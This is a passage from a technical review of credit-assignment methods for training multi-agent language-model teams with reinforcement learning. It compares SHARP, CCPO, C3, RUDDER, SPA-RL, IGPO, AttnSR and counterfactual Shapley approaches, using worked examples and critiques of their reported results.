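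Two published cases illustrate the rule. One question asked what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. With the worker's search results, the planner correctly answered 92%. With the results masked, it guessed 85%, so the worker earned +1. The other question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner gave that answer. With the worker masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", and the paper classes the worker as harmful. But the worker was right about the history and was the only agent that had looked up the facts. It was classed as harmful because leave-one-out credit passes on the evaluator's mistakes.

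Masking also leaves the other workers' recorded responses in place. If a second worker based its search on the first worker's finding, its response still contains that finding after the trainer masks the first worker's response, so the first worker's credit comes out too low.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports that its method, SHARP, averages 32.56% accuracy over four question-answering benchmarks. The strongest baseline, MATPO, has a similar planner and workers but a shared reward, and it averages 30.81%. SHARP's gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, a relative gain of 5.7%. The paper's headline gain over multi-agent baselines is 14.05%, which is relative to the mean of four systems (28.55%). The four are MATPO, two weaker trained systems, and an untrained planner-worker team.

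On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several lookups, the paper also switched each kind of credit on separately.

| Credit used in training | MuSiQue accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Both | 50.76% |

The paper concludes that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other, because they add 3.76 points together but only 0.6 and 1.0 separately. But the test set has only 200 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the pattern could easily be due to chance.

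Harmful worker calls fell from 5.48% to 4.40% of all calls, and useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. Masking any one of the remaining calls, more than 80% of the total, did not change the score, so most workers get a credit of zero in most runs. Computing the credits roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained agents used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of about 9,100.

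### CCPO: subtracting the Solver's own score

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trains two agents on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers. For each problem, the trainer samples four joint runs and has the Solver answer four times without the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's credit in each joint run is that run's score minus the score of one solo answer. CCPO squeezes this credit into the range from −1 to 1, then compares it with the Thinker's credits in the other three runs.

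Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead mixes the joint and solo scores. The joint score counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

The solo score acts as a baseline, and the paper proves that subtracting it doesn't bias the Thinker's gradient, because CCPO samples the solo answers separately from the joint runs. The paper also proves that the subtraction reduces noise if the solo score is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average, so the solo score should be compared with that average instead. Among four runs on the same problem, a separately sampled solo score doesn't help identify which of the Thinker's messages was best, and it adds random noise.

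Suppose the joint runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their paired solo answers score 1, 0, 1 and 0. The credits are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the successful first run gets the same credit as the failed fourth run. If all four joint runs succeed, plain GRPO makes no update, but CCPO still makes one whenever the solo scores differ, and that update is pure noise. Subtracting the average of the four solo scores instead would avoid both problems, but the comparison within the group would cancel that average and leave plain GRPO.

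The results are consistent with a weak effect. Under GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it gained 1.0 to 2.2 points with every model. On the much smaller AMC23, it gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. Under a different optimiser, GSPO, it lost 2.6 points on MATH500 with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward because the evaluator also had to score the solo answers.

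Removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models tested, which shows that the trained Solver uses what the Thinker writes.

### C3: replacing one response in a fixed context

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace a single response instead of removing an agent. Their method is C3, which first stood for Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment. At a chosen point in a run, the trainer keeps everything before it and has the same agent write n alternative responses to that history. The rest of the team then finishes the run c times from each alternative. The credit of alternative j is its average score minus the average of the others:

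$$\hat A_j \;=\; \hat Q_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k$$

Suppose four queries written from the same plan lead to average scores of 0.85, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1. Their credits are +0.4, +0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. The credits always sum to zero, so C3 doesn't divide the task score. It estimates the same advantage as COMA, but it does so by finishing the runs, while COMA uses a critic's predictions.

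Chen and colleagues also analyze the error introduced by removing a message instead of replacing it. Later agents then read an input that the real team would never produce, which accounts for part of the change in score. This error is the same for every alternative message at a given point in the run, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But it varies between points, which distorts comparisons between agents, and extra sampling doesn't reduce it. In a test with three agents on 150 mathematics problems, removing the first agent's message changed the team's score by an average of 0.20 in absolute terms at the points where the message mattered most. The average signed change was only 0.02, because the team sometimes did better without the message and sometimes worse. Some of this variation is sampling error. Comparing a message with what the agent would otherwise have written is more useful for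 training, since an update can only change the Planner's plans, not remove the Planner from the team.

#### How noisy the credits are

The sampling noise in a C3 credit has variance σ²n/(c(n−1)), where n is the number of alternatives, c is the number of continuations per alternative, and σ² is the variance of the score once a response is fixed. In six workflows, the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times this value. With pass-or-fail scores, σ² can be as high as 0.25, so four alternatives with four continuations each give a standard deviation of up to 0.29. The formula doesn't depend on the number of agents, but a fixed budget has to be divided among all the responses. If eight alternatives are divided among five responses, some responses get fewer than the two that C3 needs for a comparison.

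A more serious problem in longer teams is that early responses matter less. Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives for the first response in each workflow and continued each one four times. They split the continuations into halves and measured how well the rankings of the alternatives from the two halves agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Workflow | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance | Agreement |
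|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one response each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two responses each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Four agents, two in parallel | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three agents in a chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five agents in a chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents in a chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem. The alternatives to its response differ so little in value that four continuations are too few to measure the difference. Credits for early responses in long runs are therefore likely to be mostly noise unless the trainer uses far more compute to estimate them.

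A critic does worse where the comparison is possible. On held-out points from the two-agent workflow, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each, while a critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. A ranking from a second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation one could expect.

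#### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team of Qwen3-4B models on mathematics, with five training seeds per method. With responses limited to 512 tokens, the team scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, 74.5% with a shared reward and 69.3% with a critic. The token limit probably explains much of the gap. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5% before training, and 89.5% after training with C3, 88.9% with the critic and 89.0% with the shared reward. The shared-reward run later collapsed, so its score is from before the collapse. Under the short limit, the agents may mostly have learned to finish in time, and learned this best with C3.

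In the longer setting, C3 used 120 million training tokens, while training with the critic used 192 million. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions to each plan, for a total of ten responses. The baselines ran the whole team eight times per problem, for a total of sixteen.

### When a re-run measures cause and effect

The difference between two scores measures the effect of a response only if nothing else changed, so the trainer has to restore everything that affects the rest of the run, not only the text, to its state just before the response. Zhang's survey, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, finds the comparison unbiased if the trainer restores that state and the model could have produced both responses.

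Chen and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, the record contains everything the agents read, as it does for a team that only exchanges messages, and the trainer can restore it exactly. In the second, some component is random, such as a tool that returns a random sample of rows. The trainer can draw from it again, which adds noise but no bias. The third involves hidden state, which neither the record nor a fresh draw can reproduce, so no guarantee applies. For example, if the Database agent's query deleted rows from the orders table, showing the Analyst the old text again doesn't bring the rows back, and the re-run uses a different database from the original.

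Coding agents change files as they work, so trying a different continuation from the same point requires a copy of the whole environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks the environment partway through a run, tries another continuation in the copy and uses the difference between the two outcomes as credit. On the 500 real software issues of SWE-bench Verified, agents trained this way solved 36.2%, compared with 33.3% for plain GRPO with the same amount of GPU time. The forked runs could also have helped by finding better solutions to train on. To test this, the original run was replaced with a better fork in a control that then used plain GRPO. That control did worse than using the forks for credit.

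Restarting a model from saved text may not restore its exact internal state. When a model rereads text it wrote, it does the arithmetic in a slightly different order, and the small rounding differences can change later tokens. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested how this affects credits for single tokens at points where a model was close to choosing a different token. In the main test, restarting from the text changed whether a credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases. Repeating an identical replay from the saved internal state changed it in 15.1%. Most changes were between zero and a small credit, and they averaged out to almost zero, so they matter most to methods that select individual tokens by their credit. Software that keeps the order of the arithmetic the same removed all the disagreement.

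A credit should also be reported with its reference, which is whatever the trainer put in the response's place. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) scores a pool of five messages in full, then with one message replaced by a neutral one, and then with that message deleted. The drop from the full pool to the neutral replacement measures whether the message's content helped, and the further drop after deletion measures the effect of having any message there. The study also looks for messages that propose a wrong answer but still reliably improve the final result. Two human readers checked 25 answers from messages labelled helpful, and both judged 22 of them wrong. A re-run credits such messages even though a judge that grades each message by its answer would penalise them.

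A contribution's credit also depends on who finishes the run, so this must be stated too. A query that returns delivery times in seconds may be worth 0.9 if the Analyst converts them to days and 0.3 if it doesn't. C3 uses a snapshot of the team from when it produced the run, so its credits hold only for that team, and the query's credit is out of date once the Analyst learns to convert units.

### Comparing runs with the same luck

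Even when a re-run restores the original state perfectly, its outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose a good plan raises the team's chance of success from 45% to 55%. The difference in score between one run with the plan and one without it is +1, 0 or −1, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.70. A trainer would need to average about 135 such pairs for a 95% chance of getting even the sign of the effect right. SHARP uses a single re-run per worker, so it must label some workers harmful or useful by chance. Repeating the re-run without the worker would remove only part of this noise, because the original run is still a single sample.

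Using the same random numbers in both runs removes part of this noise. The variance of a difference between two scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R - R') \;=\; \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(R') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, R')$$

The covariance is zero when the two runs have independent luck. Sharing luck makes them tend to succeed and fail together, so the covariance becomes positive and the variance of their difference falls. The average difference stays the same because each run on its own is still an ordinary sample from the model. In the best case, the runs end differently only when the plan changed the outcome, which happens in 10% of pairs. Every difference then has the right sign, and 29 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

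Two runs of a language model can share the same randomness, because sampling a token amounts to adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. If both runs add the same numbers and the scores are similar, they usually pick the same token. In the earlier example, the Planner's plans made no difference, but it got a quarter of the credit because the Database agent was re-run with new random numbers. If the Database agent ignores the plan, then with shared numbers it writes the same query in both runs, and the Planner gets exactly zero credit. Reusing an ordinary random seed often isn't enough, because one extra word early in the re-run shifts every later random number by one place.

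*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same aim but predates language model agents. Its method uses hindsight to estimate the return other actions would have produced, while holding as many outside factors constant as possible.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for search agents called TWICE. The paper's authorship is unconfirmed, so its figures deserve less weight than the arithmetic above. TWICE ties each random number to a turn, a line and a position in the line, so that the two runs return to using the same random numbers after a response of a different length. Surio and colleagues report that the credit had the wrong sign for 6.9% of decisions with a noticeable effect, against 21.7% for re-runs with independent random numbers. Sharing random numbers reduced the variance by 57%, which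 would cut the 135 pairs above to about 58. The method works best when the search tool returns the same results for the same query. When the researchers made the tool swap passages at random, the correlation between paired runs fell from 0.57 to 0.36.

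## Splitting credit among an agent's responses

C3 and TWICE assign credit to single responses by re-running the task from points within a run, but a run of 30 responses has too many points to re-run from. It takes less compute to estimate what each response was worth from the record of the finished run. The trainer can ask a judge, train a model to predict the final score, or measure which earlier responses the agent attended to when it wrote its answer.

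### Signed labels from a judge

Yang and colleagues start from the Shapley credit φ of one agent and divide it among that agent's k responses. The judge's label s is +1 for a response that pushes in the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 for one that works against it and 0 for one that does neither. The weight and the credit of response t are then

$$w_t \;=\; \frac{1}{k} + \lambda\,(s_t - \bar s), \qquad r_t \;=\; w_t\,\phi$$

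where s̄ is the agent's mean label and λ, which is at most 0.5, sets how much the labels matter. The k terms of 1/k add up to 1, and deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The weights therefore sum to 1 for any set of labels, and the responses' credits sum to exactly φ.

Suppose the Database agent has a credit of 0.6 and three responses. It writes a correct query (+1), lists a database table's columns a second time (0) and tries a query on the wrong date column (−1). The mean label is 0, and with λ = 0.5 the credits are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The last column of the table applies the same labels to an agent that lowered the score of a run that still succeeded and has a credit of −0.2.

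| Label | Weight | Credit if φ = 0.6 | Credit if φ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.833 | 0.5 | −0.167 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.2 | −0.067 |
| −1 | −0.167 | −0.1 | 0.033 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

For the harmful agent, the signs flip. A response labelled +1 added to the harm and gets the largest penalty, while one labelled −1 worked against the harm and gets a small reward.

The judge therefore needs the sign of φ before it labels anything. Yang and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their definition of the labels refers to the direction of the agent's contribution, but in discussing judge reliability they write that a judge only has to decide whether a message fits the agent's intended role. By that standard, a correct query from a harmful Database agent gets +1 for fitting its role, and so receives the largest penalty. A trainer could avoid the problem by having the judge label responses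 as helpful or harmful to the task and multiplying the label term by the absolute value of φ. The credits would still sum to φ.

#### What a redundant response earns

In the example, the second listing of the columns gets 0.2, a third of the agent's credit, although Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that redundant steps receive almost no reward. They also describe the rule as giving a redundant response about the even share, φ/k.

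Even that holds only when the +1 and −1 labels roughly balance. If an agent has p responses labelled +1 and n labelled −1, the weight of a neutral response is (1 − λ(p − n))/k. With λ = 0.5, this weight is positive when p − n is below 2 and negative when it is above 2. The table gives an example for an agent with a credit of 0.6.

| Labels | Each +1 response | Each neutral response | Each −1 response |
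|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| +1, +1, 0 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Eight +1, two 0 | 0.12 | −0.18 | |

In the last row, a harmless repetition loses more than a good query gains. The rule rewards or punishes a redundant response depending on how many good responses the agent wrote in the same run.

The rule also compares an agent's responses only with each other. If the judge labels all three of the Database agent's responses −1, each still gets 0.2. A Planner that responds once gets its full credit whatever label the judge gives the plan. The judge's mistakes can't be detected from the total either. If the judge labels the faulty query +1, the credits become 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which still sum to 0.6.

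The judge labels the run in one pass, and the only re-runs needed are those for the Shapley values. The responses' credits add up exactly to their agent's credit, and because λ is at most 0.5, no response's credit can exceed the agent's in magnitude. Many systems use a judge without fixing the total credit in this way. *AgentEvolver* (2025), for example, turns "good" and "bad" labels into step rewards of +1 and −1, so the total can grow with the length of the run.

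### Credit as a change in the predicted score

The learned critic in the first section produced credits of another kind, since each response's advantage was the change in the predicted score. If g₀ is the prediction at the start of the run and g_t is the prediction after response t, then the credits are

$$c_t \;=\; g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \;=\; g_T - g_0$$

When the credits are added up, every prediction between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum equals the last prediction minus the first. Once the evaluator has scored the run, the trainer can use the true score R as the last prediction, and the credits then sum to R − g₀.

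In the delivery example, the critic predicted 0.6 at the start and the run scored 0.85, so the four credits (+0.1, −0.4, +0.5 and +0.05) sum to 0.25. No response gets credit for the other 0.6, which the critic predicted for this team on this question before anyone had responded. Since that prediction doesn't depend on any response, leaving it out has the same effect as subtracting a baseline.

A change in the critic's prediction compares a response with what usually happens at that point, whereas the Shapley value compares the agent with a stand-in. The Database agent's two queries get −0.4 and +0.5, or 0.1 in total, because the agent caused most of the trouble that it later fixed. A Database agent that always writes the correct query at the first attempt would get close to zero, since the critic's prediction would already account for a correct query. Its Shapley credit would still be large,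 because the team would fail without the agent.

#### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a general method for delayed rewards. It trains a network on completed runs to predict the final score at every step, and uses the differences between consecutive predictions as rewards. Because the network is never perfect, it adds a correction at the end, equal to the true score minus the sum of the rewards already given.

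RUDDER gives the first step the whole first prediction, so no credit is left unassigned. The next table shows this for the delivery run, assuming the network predicts 0.82 after the Analyst's answer.

| | Prediction afterwards | Change in prediction | RUDDER's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.6 | | |
| Plan | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faulty query | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Corrected query | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
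| Answer | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Correction | (true score 0.85) | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 0.25 | 0.85 |

With the correction, the per-step rewards add up exactly to the task score, however bad the predictions are. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new rewards is then the same as under the original score, though bad predictions still slow learning down.

Accurate predictions also let the trainer judge a response by its own reward and ignore the noise in everything that follows. If the prediction of 0.3 after the faulty query is right, runs that continue from there score 0.3 on average, so the rewards still to come average zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal when the later rewards average zero at every step.

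Training the predictor can go wrong in two ways. First, later steps often contain all the information needed to predict the score. For example, the Analyst's answer repeats the figures from the query, so a network can predict the score from the answer and learn nothing about the query. To counter this, RUDDER feeds the network only the differences between consecutive steps, which makes it hard to recover earlier contributions from later ones.

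The other problem is that a network that makes a fresh prediction at every step will vary a little even when nothing important has happened, and each variation becomes a small false reward. These false rewards cancel in the total, but individual steps still get the wrong credit. To reduce this variation, RUDDER uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a memory from step to step and whose predictions tend to stay the same until it stores something new.

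On three small tasks built around delayed rewards, RUDDER learned faster than every alternative that Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried, and its lead grew with the delay. Its advantage was much less clear on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than plain PPO on 32 and more slowly on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower on 23. The gains were largest in games such as Bowling, where the points arrive long after the throw. RUDDER also requires training a second network, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs perform poorly on very long sequences.

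For text generation, a predictor already exists, because training on human feedback uses a reward model, a network that scores a complete response. *RED* (2024) uses this model to score the text so far after each token and takes the change in score as that token's reward, so the rewards sum to the full score without any new network. However, reward models are trained on finished responses, so their scores for partial ones may mean little. *RREDCoT* (2026) instead redistributes reward over segments of a chain of reasoning, and also requires the total to stay the same.

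### Learning each step's share from the total

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a *progress estimator*, a language model with a small extra network on top that gives a number ĉ for each response. It never sees a correct value for any single response. Training only pushes the sum over the run towards the final score, by minimising

$$\Bigl(\sum_{t} \hat c_t \;-\; R\Bigr)^2$$

averaged over many runs. Zhang describes the method as a difference between progress scores that lie between 0 and 1, like RUDDER's differences between predictions. Wang and colleagues' definition is different. Their estimator outputs each credit directly, and nothing requires the running total halfway through a run to be a good prediction of the result. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) draws the same line between RUDDER and earlier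 methods that fit a sum of step rewards to the total by least squares.

A run's total score doesn't determine how to divide it among the responses. Suppose every run has a plan and one query, and the run scores 1 with a good query and 0 with a bad one. An estimator fits these scores perfectly if it gives the plan 0, the good query 1 and the bad query 0, but also if it gives them 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The data determine only the gap of 1 between the two queries. Unless some runs have no plan, whether the bad query gets zero or a penalty depends on how the estimator is trained. The gap is enough to compare the queries, but the sign of a single credit means little here.

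Wang and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on expert runs, then sampled ten runs per task to train the estimator. During reinforcement learning, they replaced the final score with the estimated credits and added a bonus of 0.5 for every action that the environment could execute. A run of 20 executable actions receives 10 points in bonuses before discounting, while the estimated credits sum to about 1 if the task succeeds. The estimated credits sum to approximately the final score, but the training rewards don't because they include the bonus, which also favours longer runs.

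The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The agent completed 79.1% of the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 73.9% for plain PPO and 75.4% for the best of the other methods. Removing either the executability bonus or the progress credits lowered this to 77.6%. The full method therefore solved seven more tasks than PPO, but only two more than with either part of the reward alone. On two other benchmarks, WebShop and VirtualHome, it beat the next-best method by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

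The controls provide better evidence for the estimator. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on random step rewards and on the final score divided equally among the steps. Neither method clearly beat plain PPO, and some of these agents did worse. So per-step rewards help only if the division carries some information. The estimator's advantage over PPO was also larger on long tasks, reaching a relative 25% on tasks of 25 to 29 steps, but it did worse than PPO on tasks of fewer than five steps.

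The estimator needs its own sampled runs, a training phase and an extra model pass over every run. *T2SPO* (2026) avoids the training phase by using TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts values from a table of examples. T2SPO uses past successful runs as the examples to estimate how far each new step is from success. It adds the resulting credit to the task-level reward rather than dividing a fixed total among the steps. Its success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop were higher than those published for GRPO.

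### Information gain

When a question has one known answer, the agent's own model can act as the predictor. IGPO (information gain-based policy optimization), a 2025 method for agents that gather information over several turns, measures the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. A response's credit is the increase in that probability.

Suppose the correct delivery time is six days. The model assigns that answer a probability of 0.10 at the start, 0.12 after the plan, 0.08 after the faulty query and 0.70 after the corrected one. Each response's credit is the change in probability that follows it, so the plan gets +0.02, the faulty query −0.04 and the corrected query +0.62. The credits sum to 0.60, the final probability minus the initial one.

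That total is the growth in the model's confidence in the right answer rather than the task score, so information gain doesn't conserve the score. IGPO combines information gain with a reward for the final answer. The extra computation is modest, because the trainer only appends the known answer to the history after each response and computes its probability. The method doesn't need a judge, a second network or re-runs.

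The requirement for a known answer is more restrictive. A software bug has many correct fixes, so the probability of one particular patch is a poor measure of the agent's progress. Useful work can also go uncredited. For example, a query that rules out a tempting but wrong interpretation may be essential without changing the probability of "six days".

### Attention as a guide to what mattered

When a language model predicts a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which affects how much that earlier token contributes to the prediction. *AttnSR* (2026) uses these weights to determine which responses get credit. It adds small rewards to the earlier responses and keeps the task score at the end of the run.

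#### Which responses get the reward

The trainer first measures how much each response attended to every earlier response and to the tool result that followed it, in six of the model's layers. This gives a table G for each layer, where G[j,k] is the attention from response j to step k. The trainer then works backwards from the final response, which has a relevance of 1. The relevance of an earlier step k is

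$$a_k \;=\; 0.85 \sum_{j>k} a_j\, G[j,k]$$

A response can be relevant because the answer drew on it directly, or because it contributed to another response that the answer drew on. Each link in such a chain reduces the relevance by 15%, in addition to the effect of the attention weights.

Suppose that in the delivery run the Analyst's answer puts a weight of 0.4 on the corrected query, 0.1 on the plan and 0 on the faulty query. The corrected query puts 0.2 on the plan and 0.2 on the faulty query, and the faulty query puts 0.3 on the plan. The relevances are then 0.34 for the corrected query, 0.06 for the faulty query and 0.16 for the plan.

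Models tend to attend to recent text, so the method shifts some weight towards earlier steps before it turns the relevances into shares that sum to 1. In this example the shares are 36% for the plan, 7% for the faulty query and 57% for the corrected query. With several layers, the method combines their shares, giving more weight to steps on which the layers agree.

#### Size and sign

Attention doesn't reveal whether a response helped. AttnSR takes the sign from the result of the whole run, and the reward of an earlier response is

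$$r_k \;=\; 0.25\; C\,(R - \bar R)\; q_k$$

where q_k is the response's share, R̄ is a running average of recent task scores, and C is a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence is high when the final response gives a good part of its attention to earlier steps, when the shares concentrate on a few steps, and when the layers agree. If the run scores 0.85, the running average is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.8, then the amount to distribute is 0.05. The plan gets 0.018, the faulty query 0.003 and the corrected query 0.028.

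All of these rewards have the same sign, because R − R̄ is the same for the whole run, so even the faulty query gets a small positive reward in a good run. If the Analyst had then made a mistake and the run had scored 0, the amount to distribute would be −0.12, and the corrected query would get the largest penalty, −0.068, because the answer relied on it most. Unlike Yang and colleagues' labels, AttnSR can't separate good responses from bad ones within a run, only relevant responses from irrelevant ones.

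The method's rewards don't add up to the score either. The final response still gets the full 0.85, and the added rewards bring the total to 0.90. The total is never more than 0.25 away from the score, but the added rewards could in principle change which policy is best. AttnSR reads the attention during a pass over the run that PPO makes anyway, and it needs no judge, predictor or re-runs. However, it must recompute attention for the six layers, and its developers haven't measured the extra time or memory.

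#### Results

The main experiments used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). WebShop and ScienceWorld also give partial scores for incomplete work.

| | PPO | PPO with AttnSR |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| ScienceWorld success | 28.6% | 30.9% |
| ScienceWorld score | 44.5% | 46.4% |
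| WebShop success | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| WebShop score | 70.7% | 69.7% |

The clearest result is on ALFWorld, where the PPO agent failed 24 of 274 tasks and the AttnSR agent failed 8. The AttnSR agent solved 20 of the tasks that the PPO agent failed, and failed 4 that the PPO agent solved (p = 0.002).

A positional control tests whether attention matters. Like AttnSR, it distributes a signed reward based on R − R̄, but it gives later steps larger shares. The agent trained with it reached 92.3%, improving less than a fifth as much as with AttnSR. However, the control also lacks the confidence factor, so it usually distributes larger amounts, and it favours late steps, whereas AttnSR deliberately shifts weight towards early ones. A fairer control would have kept the confidence factor and divided the reward equally or at random.

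The gains on ScienceWorld are small. The increase in success has a p-value of 0.040, which isn't significant after correction for testing three benchmarks. The agent did take fewer steps, averaging 21.5 instead of 30.7. On tasks that both agents solved, the average fell from 11.1 steps to 7.4, so giving up earlier doesn't explain the whole reduction. There was no detectable benefit on WebShop, where the average run grew from 5.9 steps to 8.0. Step rewards may help less on WebShop because its runs are short, but three benchmarks are too few to establish that.

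Each result comes from one training run per method. The p-values account for variation in the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, which can easily move a success rate by several points. Smaller models also improved, from 79.6% to 87.2% with 3 billion parameters and from 88.0% to 91.2% with 4 billion, which makes it less likely that the gains on ALFWorld are due to chance alone.

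AttnSR does not clearly outperform a language model judge. An agent trained with an adapted version of TARL, in which a language model grades each turn, solved 265 of the 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 266 for one trained with AttnSR. The main reason to use attention is therefore that it takes fewer resources.

A version for GRPO does keep the total fixed. It gives more of a run's advantage to tokens in relevant steps and less to the others, without changing the run's average advantage. With the 3-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 12.4% to 20.1%. However, more than a third of the runs under both methods failed because the agent broke the required format, so the gain is little evidence that the method assigns credit better.

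### Steps and text spans as Shapley players

When each piece of work is credited with the change in predicted score it produces, its credit depends on the order in which the agent wrote the pieces. Suppose the Analyst's answer has a figure and an explanation, and a reward model gives 0.5 to the figure alone, 0.1 to the explanation alone and 0.9 to both together. If the figure comes first, it gets 0.5 and the explanation gets 0.4. If the explanation comes first, it gets 0.1 and the figure gets 0.8. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 0.65 to the figure and 0.25 to the explanation regardless of which came first.

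SCAR, a 2025 method by Cao and others that Yang and colleagues cite, divides a reward model's score in this way among the tokens or spans of a text. The credits sum to the full text's score minus an empty text's score, so they add up to the full text's score if the empty text scores zero. The players are pieces of existing text, so the trainer doesn't have to generate anything new. But every combination of pieces needs its own score, so longer texts require larger spans or the sampling methods described earlier.

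A more basic difficulty is that deleting spans may leave ungrammatical text, and the reward model was trained on little text of that kind. Deleting whole responses from a run would also have the same problem as SHARP's masking, because later responses would still contain what the deleted ones had found.

#### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats the agent's actions as the players and re-runs the task instead of deleting text. For each coalition, the method replaces the actions in it with new ones from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own current policy. The original run's score minus the altered run's score measures what those actions contributed. When the altered run is in the same situation as the original and takes the same action, it reuses the original outcome, including any luck. Otherwise, it draws a new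 random outcome.

Their main example separates skill from luck. The agent's first action chooses one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the score is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the score right after the first action, and the agent's later actions don't affect it. The table gives the Shapley credits for an agent that still chooses at random, averaged over the possible replacements and without discounting.

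| Run | Score | First action | Last action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, correct last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Luck branch, coin flip won | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Luck branch, coin flip lost | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The last action on the luck branch gets no credit here, because replacing it never changes the score. With a shared reward, it would get full credit whenever the coin flip went well. Choosing the luck branch still earns credit in a winning run, but it loses the same amount in a losing run, so its credit averages zero. The first action in the successful skill run gets positive credit because the agent scores higher in that run than it usually does when it chooses its first action again.

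The credits sum to the original score minus the score of a run in which the baseline policy replaces every action. With the agent's own policy as the baseline, these two scores are equal on average, so the credits average zero, as advantages do. Li and colleagues prove that the expected policy gradient stays the same. They also show how much the baseline affects the credits in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step gets the same credit when the baseline acts randomly, but the steps after the door get almost none when the baseline is a navigator that already has the route but ignores walls.

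Their experiments used small artificial tasks and no language models. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task, several older methods matched or beat theirs when the rewards had no added noise. With noise, their method was the most reliable, because much of the noise is common to both runs and cancels in the difference. In the other task, the agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row while a shortcut offered about half the reward. Every rival method failed when the chain was 15 steps or longer. Their method did better, but only when combined with a memory that replays important parts of earlier runs, and its performance also fell as the chain grew longer.

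With M altered runs for every original run, training takes 1 + M times as many environment steps. Li and colleagues used one altered run in the skill-and-luck task, where the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes and so still took fewer steps overall. In the other task they used 16, and they acknowledge that the reduction in episodes didn't make up for the extra simulation.

This method would take more computation for language model agents, and less of the luck would cancel out. In a small grid world, an altered run can return to a position from the original run and reuse its outcomes from there. A language model agent's situation includes the whole history, so after one changed response the altered run never matches the original again, and every later response must be generated anew, with new luck. Sharing random numbers between the two runs, as TWICE does, could recover part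 of the benefit, but nobody has yet combined the two methods.

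## Locating the error in a failed run

Yang and colleagues drop the Shapley value for failed runs because the credits would sum to zero and might penalise attempts at repair. But credits that sum to zero can still differ between agents, just as the advantages in a GRPO group differ between runs.

### Shapley credit when the score is zero

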